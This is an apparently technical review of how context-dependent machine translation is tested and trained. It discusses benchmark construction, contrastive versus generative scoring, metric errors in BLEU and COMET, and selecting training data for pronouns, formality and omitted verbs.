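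In *CULTURE-CMT*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used models to screen for comments that depend on context. To test translation into English, they collected 40,000 Chinese social-media comments and the posts they appeared under. In one comment, the writer will watch anyone except "Ziwei". The name suggests a character from a television drama, but the post is about a tennis tournament, and Ziwei is a nickname for the player Alexander Zverev.

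Rules and a language model cut the 40,000 comments to about 5,000. The researchers then compared machine translations made with and without the context to confirm that the context mattered, which left about 3,000. Removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics reduced these to 2,205. Three graduate students reviewed all of these and kept 572, or 26%. They also removed private and offensive material, so not every rejection means the automatic steps had made a mistake. Even so, the number of rejections is a strong reason not to skip the human review. Of the final items, 365 depend on context and the other 207 test only slang.

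### Writing the items instead

Researchers can avoid much of this filtering by writing items that need the context. For *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues (2017) wrote two English-to-French sets of 200 items each, modelled on real subtitles. Each item offers a right and a wrong translation of a sentence, and a system passes if it gives the right one a higher probability.

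The pronoun set has 50 groups of four items. In one group, someone who hates flies is told "Don't worry, I'll kill it for you". The four items differ in the French word that the previous sentence uses for the flies: "mouches" (feminine), "moucherons" (masculine), "araignées" (feminine) or "papillons" (masculine). Bawden and colleagues deliberately included the last two, which mean spiders and butterflies, to test whether a system makes the pronoun agree with the previous French sentence even when that sentence is mistranslated. A system that ignores the previous sentence prefers the same pronoun all four times, so it is right exactly twice. Their system without context did score 50% overall, with 80% on masculine singular pronouns and 20% on feminine ones.

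The other set tests word choice. In "It's a little steeper than I was expecting", "steeper" should be translated with "cher" (expensive) after a question about paying £50 and with "raide" (steep) after a question about sore feet. Other items are more debatable. When the previous sentence translates "crazy" as "dingue", the set counts "dingue" as right in the next sentence and the synonym "fou" as wrong. Repeating the word is better style, but many readers would accept either, and Bawden and colleagues report no check of whether other French speakers agreed with their judgments. Writing the items by hand guarantees a balanced test, but what counts as an error still depends on the writer's own reading.

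They also put every clue in the previous sentence. They acknowledge that real clues can lie elsewhere, but they first wanted to find out whether systems could use any context at all.

### What filtering costs, and how to report the scores

Careful filtering leaves small test sets. CULTURE-CMT has 204 items that depend on context and don't involve slang. For a model that fails 14% of them, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. That is larger than the differences between three of the models Wu and colleagues tested, which failed 12.3%, 12.7% and 14.2%.

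The filtered items also no longer resemble ordinary use. Real subtitles do not contain equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and real users ask about law and history. A score on a filtered set can show whether a system uses context, but not how often this makes a difference that its users notice.

Researchers can deal with this by reporting the filtered score next to a score on ordinary, unfiltered text. Bawden and colleagues reported BLEU on subtitles from four film genres alongside results on their two hand-written sets. The BLEU column below averages the four genres.

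| System | BLEU on ordinary subtitles | Pronoun items | Word-choice items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the previous sentence | 25.2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reads the previous sentence separately, translates only the current one | 25.7 | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| Joins the two sentences, translates both | 25.8 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Reads the previous sentence separately, translates both | 26.4 | 72.5% | 57.0% |

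The two middle systems are practically tied on ordinary text, but one of them did no better on pronouns than a system that was not given the previous sentence. A reader who saw only the BLEU scores might wrongly conclude that both had learned to use that sentence. The pronoun scores alone would mislead in the other direction, because the best system leads by 22.5 points on pronouns but gains only about one BLEU point on ordinary subtitles.

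A third useful figure is the score on the same filtered items with the context removed. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 produced unacceptable translations for 30.1% of comments without the context and 21.7% with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its reasoning mode, did equally well either way. The judge model that graded the translations also had the context in only one condition, so part of any difference may come from the grading. Giving the judge the full context in both conditions would remove that doubt.

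## How should answers to context-dependent items be scored?

Researchers can check which of several given answers a model scores highest (contrastive evaluation), check what the model writes (generative evaluation), or compare its output with a reference using a general metric such as BLEU or COMET. Generative evaluation is closest to what users see, and it distinguishes systems that contrastive tests score alike. But it usually accepts only one word form, so it marks many correct translations as wrong.

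### One pronoun scored in three ways

Take "It works well" after "I bought a car". The reference is "Elle marche bien", with the feminine pronoun that "voiture" requires.

A contrastive test gives the model two finished translations, "Elle marche bien" and "Il marche bien", and compares their probabilities. If these are 0.06 and 0.02, the model passes. The test doesn't score any other translation, so the same model might still write "Il fonctionne bien" if it gives that sentence a probability of 0.10.

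In a generative test, the model translates the sentence and a script checks the translation for the expected word, such as the French pronoun "elle". Wicks and Post require only the expected word, so a translation with the wrong pronoun passes if "elle" occurs elsewhere in it. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, also require that none of the wrong alternatives appear.

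The table applies the stricter rule and BLEU-2 to four possible translations.

| Translation | Correct? | Generative test | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elle marche bien | yes | pass | 1.00 |
| Elle fonctionne bien | yes | pass | 0 |
| Il marche bien | no | fail | 0.58 |
| La voiture marche bien | yes | fail | 0.41 |

BLEU-2 scores the only wrong translation higher than two of the three correct ones. In longer sentences, one pronoun has even less effect on the score. Jwalapuram, Joty and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Pronominal Anaphora in Machine Translation*, note that BLEU scores barely change with pronoun improvements that people consider substantial. The generative test accepts the synonym "fonctionne" but rejects the translation that repeats the noun.

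### What contrastive tests miss

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt compared the two kinds of test on the same systems, using Müller and colleagues' German pronoun items and a similar French set. One system was trained only on single sentences. They tested it on single sentences and then on whole passages. Two other systems were trained on passages. The "mixed" system's passages came from web pages with existing translations and from back-translated text, which a program had translated into English from German or French. The "back-translated" system's passages came only from back-translated text.

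| System | German, contrastive | German, generative | French, contrastive | French, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50.0 | 33.2 | 71.6 | 22.5 |
| Same system, given passages | 69.0 | 46.3 | 93.1 | 62.3 |
| Mixed | 76.5 | 47.8 | 95.1 | 62.5 |
| Back-translated | 77.9 | 70.5 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

The last two systems are practically tied on the contrastive tests, but they differ by 22.7 points in German and 14.8 in French on the generative tests. In French, even the system trained without any passages came within two points of the best contrastive score.

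The contrastive scores cover every item, while the generative scores leave out items where the noun is in the same sentence as the pronoun. This difference explains little of the contrast between the two sets of results. In German, 9,600 of the 12,000 items need an earlier sentence. If the last two systems did equally well on the other 2,400, their contrastive gap on the 9,600 would still be only about 1.8 points (1.4/0.8).

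The gap seems to come mainly from the mixed system writing "es" far too often, as it is the most common of the three pronouns. When the noun was in an earlier sentence, the mixed system got 94.3% of the "es" items right but only 29.9% of the "sie" items and 20.7% of the "er" items. The back-translated system scored 88.8%, 64.7% and 58.8%, respectively.

The researchers then made each system follow the reference translation up to the word before the pronoun and continue from there. The mixed system's German score rose from 47.8 to 72.2, while the other system's hardly changed, from 70.5 to 71.1. The mixed system could choose the right pronoun after human-written text but often failed after its own. A contrastive test also uses human-written text, so it doesn't measure how well a system chooses pronouns after its own output, which is the ability users depend on.

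Following the reference also fixes which German noun the system uses. In the free test, a system can choose a noun of a different gender and be unfairly failed for using the pronoun that matches it. This probably explains some failures, but it would have to affect one system far more than the other to explain the gap, and it does not explain the excess of "es".

Contrastive tests can also indicate faults that a model does not have. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) replaced a random noun in German translations with "Ding" ("thing"), a mistake that translation systems almost never make. A small model trained on a larger model's translations scored the altered sentence higher than the original in 5.3% of pairs built from human translations and 1.3% of pairs built from machine translations. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend building pairs from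 machine-written text when the aim is to predict what a model will write.

One advantage of contrastive tests is that a model cannot fail them by rephrasing the sentence. Researchers still use them to study how models work internally. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) makes ctxPro contrastive by replacing the expected word with words from other items.

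### DeepL with and without context

In 2023, Wicks and Post had DeepL translate about 10,000 items per phenomenon and language, once as single sentences and once with up to five preceding sentences. The scores are now out of date, but they show how differently the metrics respond to added context. Accuracy is the share of outputs that contain the expected word.

| Items | Accuracy | COMET | BLEU |
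|---|---|---|---|
| German gender | 48.1% → 73.3% | 0.23 → 0.31 | 29.0 → 33.8 |
| French omitted verbs | 1.3% → 32.2% | −0.34 → 0.20 | 14.9 → 33.6 |
| German formality | 44.0% → 53.6% | 0.32 → 0.32 | 26.4 → 28.4 |

Scores on the verb items start near zero because a system without context has to guess one verb out of thousands. General metrics show a clear improvement in the first two rows because every sentence in these sets contains the phenomenon, unlike in ordinary text.

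For formality, accuracy rose by 9.6 points but the COMET score did not change. Wicks and Post suspect that COMET, which rewards synonyms, represents formal and informal wording in much the same way. "Wo bist du?" and "Wo sind Sie?" both mean "Where are you?", so a metric that compares meaning is likely to score them similarly. BLEU compares the words themselves, and these sentences share only "wo", because the verb changes along with the pronoun.

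The smaller gain in accuracy on formality does not explain why its COMET score stayed flat. If scores changed only on newly correct items, each such gender item gained about 0.32 (0.08/0.252). The formality average stayed the same to two decimal places, so it rose by at most 0.01, or about 0.10 per newly correct item.

COMET scores formal and informal translations alike, which is right when the context allows both but wrong when it allows only one. In an example from Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, "It's a pleasure to meet you" follows "Thank you, Your Majesty", so the informal French "te" is wrong.

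### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent results on these tests come mostly from small and mid-sized open models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Maka and colleagues ran ctxPro on Towerbase 7B, a language model built for translation, after training it on ordinary subtitles. With up to three preceding sentences as context, it scored 63.6% on German gender, 46.9% on German formality and 23.7% on French omitted verbs. DeepL scored higher on all three in 2023, though it had more context and translated only a sample of the items.

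Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, tested Gemma 3 27B on sentences about people whose gender is clear only from the previous sentence. Average accuracy across eight languages was 47.0% without that sentence and 67.5% with it. Stating the person's gender in the prompt raised accuracy only to 72.9%. Many of the remaining errors therefore have causes other than failing to infer gender from context.

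*Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (Mohammed, Niculae and Zerva, 2025) used MuDA's labels to compare translations with references. On an English-to-Portuguese set, the pronoun score of TowerInstruct 13B, a translation model, rose from 32 to 50 out of 100 when the input included five earlier sentences and their translations. Generating 50 translations and keeping the one most similar to the others raised the score to 60. NLLB, an older kind of translation model that takes only one sentence at a time as input, scored 45. None of the four language models scored that high without context when each generated one translation. Mohammed and colleagues attribute this to guesses that happen to match the reference.

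Models score much higher when they only have to choose between translations. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, gave 12 language models the hand-written French items by Bawden and colleagues and asked which of two translations was right. They prompted the models for an answer instead of comparing probabilities, and showed every pair in both orders because some models favour the first or second position. Llama 3.2 picked the same position almost every time.

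GPT-4o chose correctly on 97% of the pronoun items when prompted to reason step by step and on 92% otherwise. The researchers scored the models' own translations only with general metrics, which do not measure how often a model wrote the right pronoun. Reasoning changed GPT-4o's COMET score by less than 0.002. The gap between the 97% and the 50% to 75% on the generative tests reflects differences in models and items as well as in scoring.

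### Correct translations that fail

Some of the errors in these scores come from the test itself. In *Automatic Reference-Based Evaluation of Pronoun Translation Misses the Point* (2018), Guillou and Hardmeier compared an automatic pronoun metric with human judgement. Eight systems had translated 250 English pronouns into French, and two native speakers marked each translation right or wrong. The metric classed each translated pronoun as identical to the reference, equivalent to it according to a fixed list, or incompatible with it.

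| Verdict of the metric | Translations | Share on which people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1,161 | 9% |
| Equivalent | 118 | 34% |
| Incompatible | 715 | 46% |

People accepted nearly half of the pronouns that the metric marked as incompatible, about 330 in all. A common cause of these mismatches is that the system chooses a noun of a different gender, as when it writes "bicyclette" where the reference has "vélo" and then correctly uses "elle". Another is an impersonal wording with "c'" or "ça". *Can Your Context-Aware MT System Pass the DiP Benchmark Tests?* (2020) likewise calls it unfair to expect pronouns to match the reference exactly.

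Such failures would matter less if they affected all systems equally, but they do not:

| System | Same pronoun as the reference | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| ITS2 (hand-written rules) | 43.6% | 47.2% |
| NYU (neural) | 42.4% | 61.6% |
| LIMSI (neural) | 36.4% | 57.6% |

Exact matching ranks the rule-based system first of these three, although people rank it last by more than ten points. The systems date from 2014 to 2017, and the metric compares linked words instead of searching the whole output, so the rates may differ on current tests. But the cause of the disagreement remains, and it will probably affect models that translate more freely even more.

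Omitted verbs have the same problem. When "And now you do" follows a line about needing to know something, the reference is "Et maintenant tu sais". "Maintenant, tu es au courant" ("now you're informed") conveys the same thing, but a test that requires "sais" fails it.

For formality, the reference often records one of two valid choices. Suppose the context leaves the choice open in a share $u$ of the items, and a system picks the same form as the subtitler in a share $h$ of those. Even a system that never makes a mistake then scores only

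$$(1-u) + u\,h$$

If $u$ and $h$ are both 0.5, the ceiling is 75%. Wicks and Post say there is little guarantee of an explicit clue in the earlier lines, but they do not estimate $u$. DeepL's score of 53.6% is therefore hard to interpret, although its 9.6-point gain shows that the context contained some useful clues.

Word matching can be too lenient as well. The official score for the gender test that Merx and colleagues used passes any translation that contains no word of the wrong gender. An empty output scores 100%, and copying the English sentence scores at least 90.7%. The same rule fails a translation that contains "le 17 mars" where the reference has "du 17 mars", because it counts "le" as a masculine word. Merx and colleagues also require a word of the right gender, so empty outputs no longer pass, but the harmless "le" still causes a failure.

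### Reducing the errors

Accepting any form on a fixed list of equivalents works poorly. Guillou and Hardmeier found that giving half credit for listed equivalents raised the metric's Spearman correlation with people's ranking of the systems only from 0.778 to 0.803. People rejected a third of these equivalents, because whether "il" can replace "ce" depends on the construction.

A test of formality can specify the required form. Merx and colleagues had Gemma translate each sentence twice, once for a formal setting and once for an informal one. It used the right form 95.0% of the time when the prompt named the form, and 93.1% when the prompt only described the situation. These figures exclude translations without a recognised marker of formality, which made up 19% of Dutch outputs and 61% of Japanese outputs in one version of the test.

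Situations also need to be described with care, because the same setting can call for different levels of formality in different languages. The researchers' first formal setting was an online forum where two people had just met. Gemma used formal language in 89.8% of the Hindi translations but only 7.4% of the German ones, which fits the German habit of addressing strangers informally online. The researchers replaced the forum with a professional conference.

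Human checks are more dependable than automatic ones. Guillou and Hardmeier recommend accepting clear matches with the reference automatically and having a person review the rest, which in their data would be 833 of the 1,994 translations. About 100 wrong pronouns, or 5% of the total, would still pass because they happen to match the reference.

A judge model could do some of this work if it is given the context. Merx and colleagues had a judge rate how well French translations preserved the meaning of the source. Giving Gemma instructions about audience and tone raised its rating by 2.4 points when the judge also received them, but lowered it by 2.3 points when the judge did not. Without the instructions, the judge may have counted deliberate adaptations as errors.

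Testing each system with and without context requires no extra judgements. Let $T$ be the true share of correct translations, $f$ the share of correct ones that fail and $g$ the share of wrong ones that pass. The measured accuracy is $(1-f)T + g(1-T)$, so if $f$ and $g$ are the same in both conditions, the measured gain is

$$(1-f-g)\,(T_{\text{with}} - T_{\text{without}})$$

The errors shrink the gain but do not create one. In Guillou and Hardmeier's data, $f$ is about 0.23 and $g$ about 0.27 when equivalents count as passes, so a true gain of 20 points would appear as about 10. However, $f$ can change with the context, for instance if a system given the earlier noun repeats it more often. The value of $f$ can also differ between systems, so a larger measured gain does not prove that a system uses context better.

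Paired items make it easier to detect a model that is right only because its default happens to match the context. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) gives credit only if a model translates a profession correctly both when the context indicates a woman and when it indicates a man. A model that always writes the masculine form gets half of the single items right but none of the pairs. If a model gets a share $a$ of single items right, and $a$ is at least half, its pair score can be anywhere from $2a-1$ to $a$, so a model with 70% on single items may score as low as 40% on pairs. Pair scores in the study were considerably lower than accuracy on single items. Some of that drop occurs because a whole pair fails if even one correct translation is wrongly marked as a failure.

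## What is lost when training data is selected for context?

Ordinary text contains few examples that need context, so researchers have tried to raise their share in translation systems' training data. This usually reduces general translation quality only slightly. When researchers replaced ordinary examples with context-dependent ones and kept the total the same, general metrics barely changed. When they trained a finished model further on selected examples alone, the metrics fell slightly, and the drop is probably real. Learning to handle one kind of context-dependent word improves translation of that kind but hardly helps with the others.

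### Fewer examples or a different mix

Selecting data can mean discarding part of a collection or changing its contents while keeping its size the same. At the 0.7% rate that Wicks and Post found in German subtitles, a million training lines would include 7,000 that depend on context. A filter might keep a quarter of all the lines but half of the context-dependent ones. Alternatively, someone might replace 7,000 ordinary lines with new context-dependent ones.

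| Training set | Lines | Context-dependent lines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000,000 | 7,000 | 0.7% |
| After the filter | 250,000 | 3,500 | 1.4% |
| After the replacement | 1,000,000 | 14,000 | 1.4% |

Both methods double the share of context-dependent lines, but the set with replacements has four times as many of these lines as the filtered set. A system trained on the filtered set could do worse because it has less text. If it does better, the reason could be the higher share or that the filter removed bad translations.

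### Keeping the best quarter of a collection

Wicks, Post and Koehn (2024) measure the first method most directly, in *Recovering document annotations for sentence-level bitext*. They first had to rebuild the documents, because most large translation collections store sentences in no particular order. Collections that keep documents whole are small. According to *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (2026), News Commentary has 10,639 English-German document pairs and Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, has 9,202.

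Wicks and colleagues worked mainly with ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages. They matched each sentence to its position on the original page and joined sentences that were neighbours in both languages. A passage ended wherever a sentence had no translation, seemed to be in the wrong language or had appeared more than 100 times. This produced 161 million English-German segments in 45.4 million passages, so the "documents" are short, at about 3.5 segments each.

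They then scored every passage with CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference, by averaging its scores over three-sentence windows that advance one sentence at a time. They trained one model on all the passages and others on the best 75%, 50% and 25%. Every model also trained on the same separate collection of single sentences, mixed in at a ratio of one to one.

All the models trained on 10 billion tokens, regardless of how many passages were left. A model with the smallest set therefore trained on each segment about 3.8 times as often as a model with the full set. The experiment measures the effect of less varied text, not of shorter training.

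These are the English-to-German results when the models could read the preceding sentences. The BLEU and COMET scores are for the WMT 2023 test set, and the last three columns give accuracy on the ctxPro test items.

| Passages kept | Segments | BLEU | COMET | Gender | Formality | Omitted verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 161 million | 40.5 | 81.5 | 57.7 | 42.2 | 7.5 |
| Best 75% | 127 million | 42.1 | 81.0 | 58.1 | 43.6 | 8.3 |
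| Best 50% | 87.9 million | 42.3 | 80.5 | 58.5 | 43.3 | 7.2 |
| Best 25% | 41.9 million | 41.9 | 81.8 | 60.4 | 44.0 | 9.6 |

BLEU is highest when half the passages are kept, while gender accuracy is highest with a quarter. Wicks and colleagues suspect that a trade-off begins between these two points. They think the strictest filter leaves passages that are more consistent in context but discards too many good translations of single sentences. They add that the ctxPro scores do not fall as BLEU does.

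The German scores fit this reading better than the rest do. Across all six languages, BLEU fell in 10 of 11 tests between the 50% and 25% cuts, by an average of about 0.35 points. But the ctxPro scores did not keep rising. Nine of the 19 went up, nine went down and one stayed the same. Some of the exceptions are large:

| Score with context | All | Best 75% | Best 50% | Best 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
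| Spanish formality | 32.6 | 31.4 | 30.2 | 16.3 |
| Spanish gender | 39.3 | 37.3 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| Polish omitted verbs | 15.5 | 18.3 | 17.0 | 12.3 |
| Polish noun endings | 40.5 | 40.9 | 41.3 | 39.9 |

The Spanish model that scored 16.3 on formality scored 33.8 when it translated each sentence alone. It could still produce the right forms, so something in the earlier sentences must have caused it to choose the wrong ones. Perhaps the training passages left after selection mostly used one form of address and the model learned to repeat it from one sentence to the next, but nobody has checked this. Wicks and colleagues describe formality as relatively unaffected, which does not fit the Spanish result.

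The fall in BLEU is also too small to establish a trade-off. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared differences in metric scores with human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. A gap of 0.27 BLEU predicted people's preference no better than chance, and a gap of 0.52 predicted it about 55% of the time. COMET, averaged over the same 11 tests, did not change between the two cuts.

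The results behind that average vary by language in a way that makes sense if the amount of text matters. COMET held steady or rose in all six tests for German, French and Spanish, which each had more than 36 million segments left. It fell in all five tests for Italian, Polish and Portuguese, which had fewer than 14 million. Wicks and colleagues warn that their COMET scores may be too high because a related metric was used to select the data, and Kocmi and colleagues advise against evaluating with the metric used for filtering. That bias should favour the strictest filter, so the falls are more believable than the rises.

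The strictest filter matched or beat the full training set in 9 of the 11 BLEU tests and on 15 of the 19 ctxPro scores. Discarding three-quarters of the passages did little harm overall, at least when the original data was unfiltered web text.

### Did the filter select for context?

CometKiwi scores translation quality and does not search for pronouns or omitted verbs. Wicks and colleagues argue that it favours context-dependent examples indirectly. Much translated text on the web comes from programs that translated one sentence at a time, and these programs often get such words wrong. To test the idea, they used ctxPro to find correctly translated pronouns and recorded how CometKiwi had ranked the passages containing them:

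| Pronoun | Its noun is in | Best quarter | Second | Third | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | an earlier sentence | 54% | 29% | 13% | 3.5% |
| Feminine | the same sentence | 46% | 30% | 17% | 6.4% |
| Neuter | an earlier sentence | 35% | 35% | 21% | 9.4% |
| Neuter | the same sentence | 30% | 36% | 24% | 10% |

Keeping only the best quarter would roughly double the share of feminine pronouns that depend on an earlier sentence, but would discard nearly half of these pronouns. The share of feminine pronouns whose noun is in the same sentence would rise almost as much, and a translator can get those right without context. Most of the pattern therefore seems to reflect good translation in general. ctxPro also finds fewer items in bad translations because it has to link words across the two languages.

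Only the remaining difference, 54% against 46%, points to context in particular. Even that is uncertain, because the paper defines "intersentential" and "intrasentential" the opposite way from usual. If the table uses the terms in their usual senses, the difference is reversed.

Cleaning data for quality can raise scores without any selection for context. *ReMova* (2026) used cleaned and uncleaned data from the same sources to train models to translate from English into Belarusian. On conversation, training on uncleaned data lowered the BLEU score of Google's Gemma 4 from 32.54 to 31.61, while training on cleaned data raised it to 34.74.

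Wicks and colleagues also trained models on single sentences from each filtered set, which helps to separate the two effects. Training on the best quarter instead of the full set raised these models' gender accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across the six languages, compared with 2.7 points for the models that learned from passages and read the context. About two points of the improvement therefore seem to come from better use of context. The filter mattered less than the context itself, since models trained on the full set of passages gained an average of 6.9 points on gender when they could read the earlier sentences.

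### Changing the mix at a fixed size

Maka and colleagues kept the number of training examples constant and changed only their content. Their English-to-German experiment on gender started with 123,000 examples from TED talks in which ctxPro found nothing that depends on context, plus 12,000 random subtitles. They then replaced these in steps with examples of the pronoun "it", first from the talks and later from subtitles. The table shows accuracy on the contrastive pronoun test by Müller and colleagues and the COMET score on ordinary TED talks, both averaged over five training runs.

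| Gender examples | Share of 135,000 | Pronoun test | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70.3% | 84.17 |
| 3,000 | 2.2% | 75.0% | 84.17 |
| 6,915 | 5.1% | 78.5% | 84.20 |
| 10,915 | 8.1% | 83.6% | 84.19 |
| 14,915 | 11.0% | 84.8% | 84.18 |
| 18,915 | 14.0% | 85.2% | 84.20 |

Accuracy rose by 15 points and COMET did not fall. The first 6,915 examples added about eight points and the last 8,000 added fewer than two, so most of the benefit came from having some examples rather than none. On ctxPro's generative test, the largest gains over a model trained on the unmodified talks were about 30 points.

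Including 38,977 examples of formality in a training set of 140,000 raised accuracy on the pronoun test only from 70.2% to 71.0%.

The same thing happened with Towerbase 7B, the language model built for translation. Maka and colleagues trained it on 50,000 subtitle examples for each of eight translation directions and replaced some of the examples in one direction at a time. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for English to Spanish:

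| Examples put in | Gender | Formality | Omitted verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,900 for gender | +21.5 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| 10,000 for formality | +0.4 | +10.1 | 0.0 |
| 1,200 for omitted verbs | +0.3 | 0.0 | +20.6 |

Only 1,200 examples, or 0.3% of all the training data, raised Spanish accuracy on omitted verbs from 31.1% to 51.7%. This gain was unusually large, and the same treatment for French formality added just 1.4 points. Across all the languages, training on one phenomenon never changed the score for another by more than 1.1 points. Maka and colleagues suggest that the model handles each phenomenon with separate internal components, but they did not test this in this study.

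Some of the learning did carry over to other languages. The Spanish examples of omitted verbs also raised accuracy by 3.7 points in German, 3.9 in French and 2.8 in Russian. Transfer was weaker for gender and almost absent for formality. Spanish is much closer to French than to German, yet the Spanish examples helped both about equally.

General quality hardly changed when Maka and colleagues ran these experiments on Towerbase and a version of NLLB, the older kind of translation model. COMET scores never changed by more than 0.12 points in any translation direction. However, the researchers replaced at most a fifth of the examples in one translation direction, and the new examples were otherwise ordinary subtitles. Training mostly on context-dependent lines could give different results.

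### Learning more from the examples already available

Replacement requires a supply of extra context-dependent examples. Maka and colleagues also tried to make better use of the ones already in a training set. Their first method, loss weighting, increases the penalty for errors on words that depend on context. A translation model normally learns by reducing the sum of $-\log q(y_j)$, where $q(y_j)$ is the probability that it gives to each correct word. The weighted version is

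$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j w_j \log q(y_j), \qquad w_j = \begin{cases} 1+\lambda & \text{if the word depends on context} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model gives the three words of "Elle marche bien" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The pronoun then accounts for 54% of the total penalty. With $\lambda = 2$ its penalty triples and its share rises to 78%, so training concentrates on the pronoun. The other two words still add to the penalty, as do all the ordinary sentences. The method needs a tool such as ctxPro to label the words, so it covers only the phenomena that the tool recognises.

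The second method needs no labels. After normal training, the model scores each example by its MaxPCXMI, the highest P-CXMI of any word in the example. P-CXMI measures how much context raises a word's log-probability. The model is then trained further on the highest-scoring examples.

In the earlier example about the car, "Elle marche bien" had a total P-CXMI of 1.28, with 1.39 for "elle" alone. A 20-word sentence with 0.08 for every word would have a higher total, 1.60, although no word clearly needs context. Ranking by the maximum instead puts the sentence about the car first, 1.39 to 0.08. In practice, selecting by the maximum improved gender and formality more than selecting by the sum and lowered BLEU less, though the sum worked better for omitted verbs.

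The table compares the methods for English to German. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Method | Gender | Formality | Omitted verbs | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 60.5% | 38.6% | 6.8% | 33.93 | 84.31 |
| Loss weighting, $\lambda=2$ | 64.4% | 39.1% | 7.2% | 33.94 | 84.30 |
| Loss weighting, $\lambda=10$ | 66.2% | 39.8% | 8.1% | 33.74 | 84.26 |
| Five more epochs on labelled examples | 68.2% | 39.5% | 6.5% | 33.60 | 84.15 |
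| Five more epochs on MaxPCXMI examples | 67.3% | 41.8% | 7.2% | 33.62 | 84.14 |

Mild weighting improved all three phenomena without a statistically significant loss on either general metric. Extra training on selected examples improved gender more but lowered both general metrics. Maka and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the training examples depart from ordinary text. A weighted model still learns from the whole set, whereas the last two models in the table finished training on a narrow part of it.

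The labelled examples also show the lack of transfer. They included 6,915 for gender and only 19 for omitted verbs, and accuracy on omitted verbs fell. MaxPCXMI does not depend on a tool's labels, but it selects examples where the model already uses the context well, so it cannot find a phenomenon that the model has not begun to learn.

### Is the lower BLEU score a real loss?

Maka and colleagues saw a clearer cost when they applied MaxPCXMI to NLLB in ten translation directions. The model first trained on 50,000 subtitle examples per direction and then trained again on the 10,000 with the highest scores. These are the average changes, with COMET on a scale of 0 to 100:

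| Extra epochs | Omitted verbs | Gender | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.4 | +1.1 | −0.42 | −0.29 |
| 2 | +4.3 | +1.4 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| 5 | +5.8 | +1.9 | −0.50 | −0.43 |

The fall in BLEU is weak evidence by itself. By Kocmi and colleagues' estimates, people would agree with a difference of this size only about 55% of the time. That figure may be too low here, because their data also support Callison-Burch and colleagues' advice to use BLEU for comparing versions of one system. But BLEU can change for no obvious reason. In one of the Towerbase experiments, the English-to-Spanish BLEU score rose by 1.56 points although the researchers had changed only German-to-English examples, while the COMET score for the same translations changed by 0.02.

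The COMET scores are stronger evidence that quality fell. In the data of Kocmi and colleagues, a difference of 0.45 points on the version of COMET used here matched human preferences about 75% of the time. COMET and BLEU both fell in all ten translation directions, with COMET falling by 0.32 to 0.62 points. The average drop in COMET is therefore not the result of one unusual direction, which *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) warns can distort an average.

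A general metric may also fail to measure what the model gained. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* used GPT-5 to pick out the 696 sentences that strongly needed context from a set of 5,967 news sentences. Even on these, giving the model the context raised a document-level version of COMET by only 0.21 and 0.64 points on two test sets. Such low sensitivity could explain why COMET did not rise for NLLB, but not why it consistently fell. Ordinary translations most likely became slightly worse. The study does not include the human ratings that would settle the question.

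It is less clear that choosing examples for context caused the loss. No method in the comparison trained the model again on 10,000 random examples per direction, and repeated training on any fifth of the data might have done similar damage. Most of the loss came in the first extra epoch, while the gains on omitted verbs and gender kept growing after it.

For ordinary subtitles, the gain seems too small to justify the lower overall quality. Wicks and Post found about 65 gender items and two omitted verbs in every 10,000 German lines. If German improved by the average amounts, five extra epochs would correct one or two more lines in 10,000 but make the translation slightly worse overall. The true benefit could be larger, since ctxPro misses many context-dependent lines, and a wrong pronoun can confuse a reader more than a slightly awkward phrase. Mild loss weighting avoids the drop in quality,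 at least in the one language pair where the researchers tried it.

### Long documents and program code

Text that needs distant context is also scarce outside translation. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) measured how much preceding text language models need to predict the next token as accurately as they would with all of it. For 75% to 80% of sequences from long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough.

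Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, tested whether selecting training data for context helps a general language model learn to handle long inputs. They started with three million documents of at least 128,000 tokens each. A separate model predicted every token twice, once from a long stretch of the document and once from only the previous 4,096 tokens. They called a token a key token if the long stretch raised its log-probability by more than 2, making it at least 7.4 times as likely, and if its probability given the long stretch was above about 0.14. The first condition is a cut-off on P-CXMI, and the second removes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the context.

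Jia and colleagues then kept the documents with the highest share of key tokens and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 6 billion tokens in each run. HELMET and RULER are both collections of tests with long inputs, but RULER is the fairer check because the researchers used HELMET to choose the cut-off.

| Documents used | Documents available | HELMET | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random long documents | 3 million | 51.66 | 78.05 |
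| More than 3% key tokens | 216,448 (7.2%) | 55.30 | 80.34 |
| More than 5% key tokens | 51,959 (1.7%) | 56.23 | 81.34 |

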